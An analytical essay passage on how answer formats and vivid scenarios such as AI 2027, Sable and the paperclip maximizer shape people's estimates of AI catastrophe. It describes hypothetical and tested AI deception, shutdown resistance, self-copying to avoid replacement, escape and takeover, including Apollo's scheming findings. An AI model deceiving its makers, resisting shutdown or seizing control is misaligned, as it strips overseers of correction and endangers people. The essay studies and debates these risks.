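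If that is the explanation, the examples helped people express what they already believed. But the examples may also have pulled their answers down. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that the risk was very small, in which case 1 in 30 million measures their belief no better than 2% does. A percentage scale could push answers up by encouraging people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99.

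The follow-up changed two things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the odds format. Format alone seems to have some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, so someone trying to express a certain level of concern might choose a higher number when answering in percentages. This would explain the direction of the change, but probably not its size.

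Grace considers whether AI researchers who answer 5% might also mean something far smaller. She argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that the many answers of 10% or more are hard to explain as attempts to express tiny probabilities. She also notes that experience with small probabilities might have lowered researchers' estimates, but those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher ones.

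These arguments make an error of that size less likely among researchers but don't rule it out. The public's median first answer was 2%, or 5% for extinction from any cause, yet both fell to millionths of a percent. Researchers who have thought more about AI risk may have done so because they were already worried. The best test would be to show experts the same examples, which the institute had not done by September 2024.

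Researchers can test which question format gives more accurate answers by asking about dangers with known frequencies. For instance, they can ask how likely an American is to die from a bee sting and compare the answers with official records. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Some formats were producing more accurate estimates than others, but at that point the experiment had data from only a few hundred people. A format that works for bee stings would be a sensible choice for questions about AI, although nobody could check that it worked equally well there.

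### What an unstable number means for experiments on stories

Vividness, in the sense used in earlier sections, did not cause the drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million, because people did not read about an AI catastrophe. They saw facts about lightning and presidents, which can change how a person uses numbers but are not evidence about whether a machine will take over.

This complicates measuring how much a story changes perceived probability. Suppose a story multiplies readers' estimates of the chance of a takeover by 1.5. Their median might rise from 2% to 3% if they answer in percentages, or from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 20 million if they answer in odds. The first change looks important and the second looks negligible, though they are proportionally the same. An experiment can still show that a story raises or lowers estimates, provided that every group uses the same format, but the size of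 the effect in percentage points may depend on the format as much as on the story.

In the same project, the format affected estimates far more than argument did. Tournament participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money to be won for succeeding. Over that time, the median AI expert's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the median superforecaster's fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The comparison is between different groups, and people with settled views are probably less affected by how a question is asked. But it suggests that many members of the public have a rough sense that the risk is low and no particular number in mind.

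The answer format had a smaller effect in AI Impacts' poll about arguments for AI risk. Some people typed their p(doom), some moved a slider, and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading any argument. Nathan Young, who worked on the poll, suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Some of the difference may also come from how AI Impacts converted ranges into single numbers. It used something like the geometric mean, which turns 5–25% into about 11%, even for a person who would have typed 20%.

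People who used the slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place. Some of the recorded changes were therefore not changes of mind. Errors like this matter because the average rise after reading an argument was small.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Forecasters sometimes spend hours on detailed scenarios before giving a number. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected predictions from political experts for about two decades, tested how working through such scenarios affects their estimates and describes the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

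In one exercise, specialists on Canada and people with other specialties considered the country's future in the 1990s, when it seemed that Quebec might secede. They thought through specific ways Canada could hold together or break up, and judged how likely each outcome was. Another exercise concerned Japan's future. The possible outcomes were mutually exclusive and covered everything that could happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. After people had worked through the scenarios, the totals were well over 100%.

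In an invented example, a specialist starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays together and a 30% chance that it breaks up. After imagining two believable constitutional compromises, the specialist raises the first figure to 80%. The specialist then imagines three believable stories about a breakup and gives each 15%, which raises the chance of a breakup to 45%. The total is now 125%, although no single estimate looks unreasonable. Support theory predicts such increases, and nothing prompts the specialist to lower the estimates for the other outcomes.

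Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and accept exceptions. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but scenario exercises inflated their estimates more than the hedgehogs', especially when the foxes were forecasting within their own specialty. Foxes could see how each story might come true, so they gave some weight to all of them, while hedgehogs tended to reject stories that conflicted with their big idea. The exercises, which consultants often recommend as a way to open people's minds, did little for the hedgehogs in Tetlock's studies and mainly confused the foxes, who were already open-minded.

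This is compatible with the finding that people become less overconfident after explaining a second outcome, if the second outcome competes with the first. Someone who has explained only a breakup benefits from considering unity, but someone who considers five futures one at a time may raise their probability estimates for all five. A knowledgeable and open-minded reader of AI scenarios could likewise raise their estimates for the Tamarisk story, an engineered pandemic, a military accident and an account of AI development going well.

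Such a reader can check for the problem by also estimating the chance that none of the catastrophes happens, then adding everything up. If the total exceeds 100%, dividing each number by the total makes them add up to 100%. For the Canadian specialist, this gives 64% for unity and 36% for a breakup. These figures are consistent but may still be wrong, and the estimate for a breakup is still 6 points higher than before the specialist imagined anything. The specialist may have learned something from the stories that justifies the rise, or may just have found them easier to imagine than the compromises.

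Tetlock's experts judged the fate of countries and had plenty of history to draw on, so his results do not show how large the same effect would be for AI.

### Dividing AI's future into parts

More recent forecasting projects have asked about several AI outcomes, and their results depend heavily on which outcomes they name. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about a broader group of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included the loss of at least half the human population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group put the chance of these at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

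A 250-fold disagreement almost disappeared when the question changed. This was not a distortion, because the second question covers more outcomes and a much longer period, so it should get higher answers. The sceptics mostly doubted that a disaster would come soon, but a reader who saw only the first pair of numbers could easily conclude that they thought AI was safe.

Lowering the threshold for a disaster can even reverse which of two groups gives the higher forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters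 had been far less worried than experts about extinction. None of these projects tested unpacking by asking about the same outcome both as a whole and in parts.

LEAP has also asked about complete scenarios. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, each with several specific claims. Forecasters predicted what share of the panel would eventually say that each description came closest to reality. This format prevents the totals from exceeding 100%, but it makes the answers easy to misread. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, criticized how the question made people choose among three scenarios. The institute had reported the average expert's answer of 23% for rapid progress as if it were the probability of that scenario.

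It is much easier for a scenario to be the closest match than to come true. If the rapid scenario made ten claims and seven came true, most panelists might well choose it over the other two, even though the future it described had not happened. The probability that all ten claims come true could therefore be far below 23%. An update to *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute has corrected its wording and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

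## Published scenarios and familiar images of AI catastrophe

In April 2025 a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed story of an AI catastrophe. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents do more and more of its research. China steals one of the company's models. During 2027 the agents speed up AI research until the newest systems far surpass people, and one of them secretly pursues goals of its own. After warning signs reach the press, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, AI systems come to run the United States and China, and in 2030 the systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, switches to a safer method and keeps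 control.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a popular blogger. With three colleagues, they wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They say they had no particular ending in mind and wrote the hopeful ending after finishing the other one.

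A scenario that always follows the most likely next event can contain too few strange events, as co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely event every month will never include anything extraordinary, but the chance of at least one extraordinary event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%. Lifland thinks the team should have included more strange events, although each one would have given critics something to attack.

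Lifland and his co-authors thought some of their own details were unlikely. In the story, the AI comes to value, for their own sake, resources and other things that are useful for almost any purpose. Lifland recalled giving that goal a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, since any exact guess about an AI's goals will probably be wrong. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put that chance close to 50% when they wrote the story. The catastrophe doesn't depend on the biological weapons, though readers probably remember them best. Lifland places the point of no return in late 2027, at least two years before the AI uses them.

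The team also tried to write a good ending in which people had much longer to make AI safe, but could not make the politics believable. Lifland found this informative, and it is some evidence that a route to such an ending is hard to find. But the experiments on imagination suggest caution, because people can mistake an outcome that is hard to picture for an unlikely one.

### The most likely year and the median year

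When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures he could imagine.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's view and not the institute's, explains why the most likely path is faster than the median forecast. The essay calls the AI 2027 scenario "unrealistically smooth" because it leaves out events such as wars, terrorist attacks and sudden tariffs on chips. Some surprises could speed AI up, but others could slow it down by much more. Adding a few specific surprises would make the story more realistically strange but less likely to come true as written. The researcher's own most likely path leads to a loss of control in 2028, but the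 essay puts the median for a story like this at around 2030 or 2031. It also predicts that people will look back on the scenario and call it too fast.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the authors' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

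| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median fell by seven years while he was working on the story. He attributes the fall mainly to the group's forecasting model, to AI test scores that surprised him, and to time spent around people who expected AGI soon. Imagining the events in detail may have contributed, but Kokotajlo worked on the same story and his median rose by a year.

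In January 2026 several newspapers reported a delay in the predicted AI catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted an old forecast that AI could code autonomously in 2027 with a new forecast of the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project objected that such reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved by about two and a half years.

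The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

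The forecasters' main evidence came from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

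All these revisions concern how soon very capable AI will arrive, and they are not evidence about what goals such a system would have or whether people could control it.

### Forecast or thriller

Reviewers found the work hard to classify. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it "rigorously researched science fiction", and Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommended reading it as both a forecast and speculative fiction.

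In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the scenario relied on narrative technique where it should have relied on forecasting. It reminded him of the Linda problem, in which people rank a feminist bank teller as more probable than a bank teller. He wrote that people love vivid scenarios but are bad at estimating probabilities from them. His suspicion is reasonable, but he did not test it.

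Marcus also tried to show how improbable the dark ending was. He supposed that it needed eight developments, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. Multiplying these chances gives about 1 in 26 billion. But the developments are not independent, since an AI that is excellent at AI research makes a better successor much more likely. If each had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be 5.8%, more than a billion times higher. Neither figure is the risk of a takeover, which could also happen later or by another route. Marcus acknowledged that a missed step would often just move the timeline back, that he could not promise AGI would not arrive within ten years, and that the world was unprepared for it.

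He had a better case when he complained that the text did not give a probability for each step. Readers cannot tell from the story alone that the authors were fairly confident about some events and gave others a 10% chance.

His doubts about the pace of progress have held up less well. He expected agents that could advance AI research to remain demonstrations for years, and thought the scenario almost certainly underestimated the time left by "years if not decades". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress. Someone who rejected the scenario's dates because it read like a thriller would have made a worse forecast.

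On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* a "scenario forecast". It describes the future its authors thought most likely, though he expected the real one to be quite different in many ways. Unlike novelists, the authors stated that their goal was predictive accuracy, published numbers that other people could check, offered prizes for rival scenarios and later graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70–90% and judged that the scenario had wrongly predicted that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026.

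The scenario's writers chose the grading method, so outsiders may reach different results. The grades also cover only the early part of the story, which is mostly about how fast AI improves. No event has tested the prediction that a highly capable system would deceive its makers and take control.

### Attacking a detail

A detail can also lead people to reject a claim that does not depend on it. Suppose a power engineer shows that the Tamarisk copies could not have blacked out two cities. That would refute the story, but not the general claim that a system might resist a shutdown, since it might do so in some other way. If a researcher found a kind of training that reliably made systems accept a shutdown, that would weaken the general claim too. Readers who give the engineer's objection as much weight as the researcher's finding will underestimate the risk.

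*AI 2027* attracted both sorts of objection. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, by a critic who mostly liked the story, separates minor details from core disagreements. One minor detail is the use of biological weapons. The critic thought the AI could instead have destroyed the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, talked people into leaving the most valuable land, and then ignored them. This objection affects only the details of the story, because people have lost control in both versions.

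A core disagreement concerns whether AI agents would make OpenBrain's research 50% faster by early 2026. The critic argued that relationships and procedures hold organizations back more than slow programming does. If so, better coding agents would speed up research much less, and the case for a sudden leap to superintelligence would be weaker. This objection addresses the argument, and evidence can bear on it. METR's November 2026 estimate counts against the objection.

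Critics also found faults in the model behind the dates. The model extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version, the first doubling of task length took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings is then

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Task length therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. Even if AI could manage only tasks lasting a billionth of a second, the forecast on this curve would still be a superhuman coder in under four years. The assumed 10% affects the forecast far more than the evidence about what AI can do today. Lifland told AXRP that outside critics had found real problems with the timelines model and that the team had changed it, but he rejected the view that such forecasting has little value. In July 2025, partly because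 of these corrections, he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

That was a proper response to a criticism of the argument for a date. The faulty curve is not evidence that a misaligned AI would be harmless. But a reader who had accepted the whole story because of who wrote it has some reason to trust those writers less, and might reasonably lower several estimates a little.

Lifland thinks the title of AI 2027 was one reason so many readers focused on when AGI would arrive. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader told Kokotajlo that he had given everyone a year left, or maybe two. Kokotajlo replied that the group had always given probabilities spread over several years, but by then people knew the project by the year in its title.

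### What the story did to its readers

Lifland believes that *AI 2027* moved many people's views in the right direction, and that newcomers who started with it probably understand the danger better. Marcus believes it worked as advertising for AI companies and sped up the race it warned about.

Neither the evidence about *AI 2027* nor the study of the Harvard event has a comparison group, though the Harvard study at least recorded people's estimates before and after. Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, but nobody knows what he would have believed if he had read a plain essay or nothing. The story's readers chose to read it, so many were probably interested or worried already, and they also lived through two years of striking news about AI. Its popularity shows that people will read a long scenario, but not how much the story changed anyone's estimate or whether the estimate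 improved.

### Stories as tests of policy

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also recommends writing scenarios to find weaknesses in a plan. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests.

While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the group realized that each country would need a way to check on the other and that much of the necessary technology did not exist, so they added a crash programme to build it. They also question laws that make developers liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI it cannot be sure is safe and a Chinese rival two months behind, and a liability law would do little about either problem. A supporter could answer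 that liability is meant for misuse by people. That answer would at least clarify which future each side has in mind.

A scenario can help test a plan even when the story is very unlikely. If the plan fails for a reason that would apply in many futures, such as having no way to verify an agreement, finding that flaw is useful. Success in one story is much weaker evidence that the plan would work, because the writer controls what everyone does.

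The proposal acknowledges several costs. Readers may argue over specifics that don't matter, and writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped. It also warns that writing out a scenario can make it seem more likely, and suggests writing several as a remedy. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) similarly warns that planners are more likely to fix on an initial estimate when they use only one scenario. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), offers five contrasting futures for testing policies, with the expectation that the real one will contain elements of each. Using several scenarios may prevent officials from fixating on one future, but Tetlock's research on experts shows that considering several in turn can inflate the estimates for all of them.

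### The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle of their 2025 book to a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from a company called Galvanic and eventually destroys humanity. They offer it as an illustration of how this could happen and do not expect events to follow it. They think the ending is easy to predict even though the route is hard to predict, just as someone playing a far stronger chess program can tell that it will win without knowing which moves it will make.

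If the story is only an illustration, showing that Sable's particular plan would fail does little damage to the book's thesis. The same kind of objection does more damage to *AI 2027*, which asks readers to judge it as a forecast. The book's chess comparison supports the story's ending only if the AI is an opponent and is as much stronger than humans as the comparison assumes. Critics dispute both claims, and a reader who finds Sable convincing still needs an argument for them.

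In his review, Bentham's Bulldog mostly argued about those two points. The five protections behind his 2.6% estimate apply to any route to takeover, so the figure would be the same if the book had no scenario. His complaint about the book's parables would apply equally to a more realistic story.

### The paperclip maximizer

In the most familiar thought experiment about AI risk, which Bostrom published in 2003, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. The example illustrates the abstract claims that a very intelligent system could have a goal that people find worthless, and that almost any goal can give a system a reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown.

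Neither claim requires a single goal, a foolish instruction or an unlimited desire for paperclips. These details can mislead readers into thinking that the danger comes from an AI taking orders too literally, and that more careful wording would remove it. In *AI 2027*, nobody asks for anything absurd, and the harmful goals emerge from training. The MIRI essay predicts that early AGIs will end up with a messy mixture of desires, as people do, which is harder to picture than a heap of paperclips. The paperclip example also leaves out people who use an obedient AI to do harm, competition between many systems, and a gradual handover of control in which no single decision looks dangerous.

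Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the second claim. In the April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, she points out that a person sent to fetch coffee does not start accumulating all the resources in the world. Geoffrey Hinton takes the opposite view in the same essay, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

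Mitchell's example shows that an intelligent agent can pursue a goal without trying to seize everything. But people who fetch coffee also care about other things, and none of them could seize the world's resources if they tried. Hinton explains why a system might have a reason to survive, but not whether that reason would outweigh its other goals, including a willingness to accept a shutdown. That depends on what training produces, which the paperclip and coffee examples can't show.

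### The film robot

The robot in films such as *The Terminator* represents a serious claim, that people might build machines whose goals conflict with human goals and then be unable to stop them. The films add a metal body, hatred of humanity, a sudden awakening and a war. A system with no body and no hatred of anyone could still do great damage through computers, money and the people it persuades or pays.

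In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, robots build factories rather than fight. Officials keep approving decisions on paper long after they have lost any real power, and there is no war for heroes to win. Bostrom's good-story bias would lead people to overlook such an ending. Someone looking for the film robot might see cheerful officials and growing factories and conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The film robot image also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which may be much easier to connect with the systems people use today.

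Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* dismisses fears of Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in *The Terminator*, and argues that everyday AI will gradually wear away people's judgment and critical thinking. The films may well hide that danger. But doubts about Skynet are not enough to rule out an AI takeover, because someone can reject a war with robots and still think a quiet takeover is likely.

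### Frightening reports of real tests

The Quanta essay mainly covers stories that people present as fact. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that when GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, it hired a person online and falsely claimed to him that it had poor eyesight. Harari left out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, suggested the website, and given it a false name and a credit card. Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. According to the essay, transcripts from the testing group Apollo Research show that the experimenters had told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and that "nothing else matters".

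Most of the experiments on stories tested the effect of adding detail, but here the storytellers made an event more alarming by leaving detail out. A listener who doesn't know about the instructions given to the model will overestimate how often a model does such things unprompted, and can correct the mistake only by learning more about the test.

The essay then goes too far the other way, concluding that there is no reason to fear AI systems resisting shutdown unless people tell them to. Two misleading anecdotes are not enough to establish that. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so the essay may have examined a different test from the one he meant. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues in the essay that a system could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body that it had to maintain. But a chess program protects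 its king without caring about it, and a system might likewise resist shutdown simply because that helps it finish a task.

Researchers who run these tests think the behaviour matters even when instructions encourage it, because users and companies also give AI systems forceful instructions. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that models occasionally schemed when they had a goal but were not strongly instructed to pursue it. They described such cases as rare, a fact missing from both Hinton's lecture and the essay's conclusion. Mitchell doubts that AI systems want anything, but thinks that one with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role.
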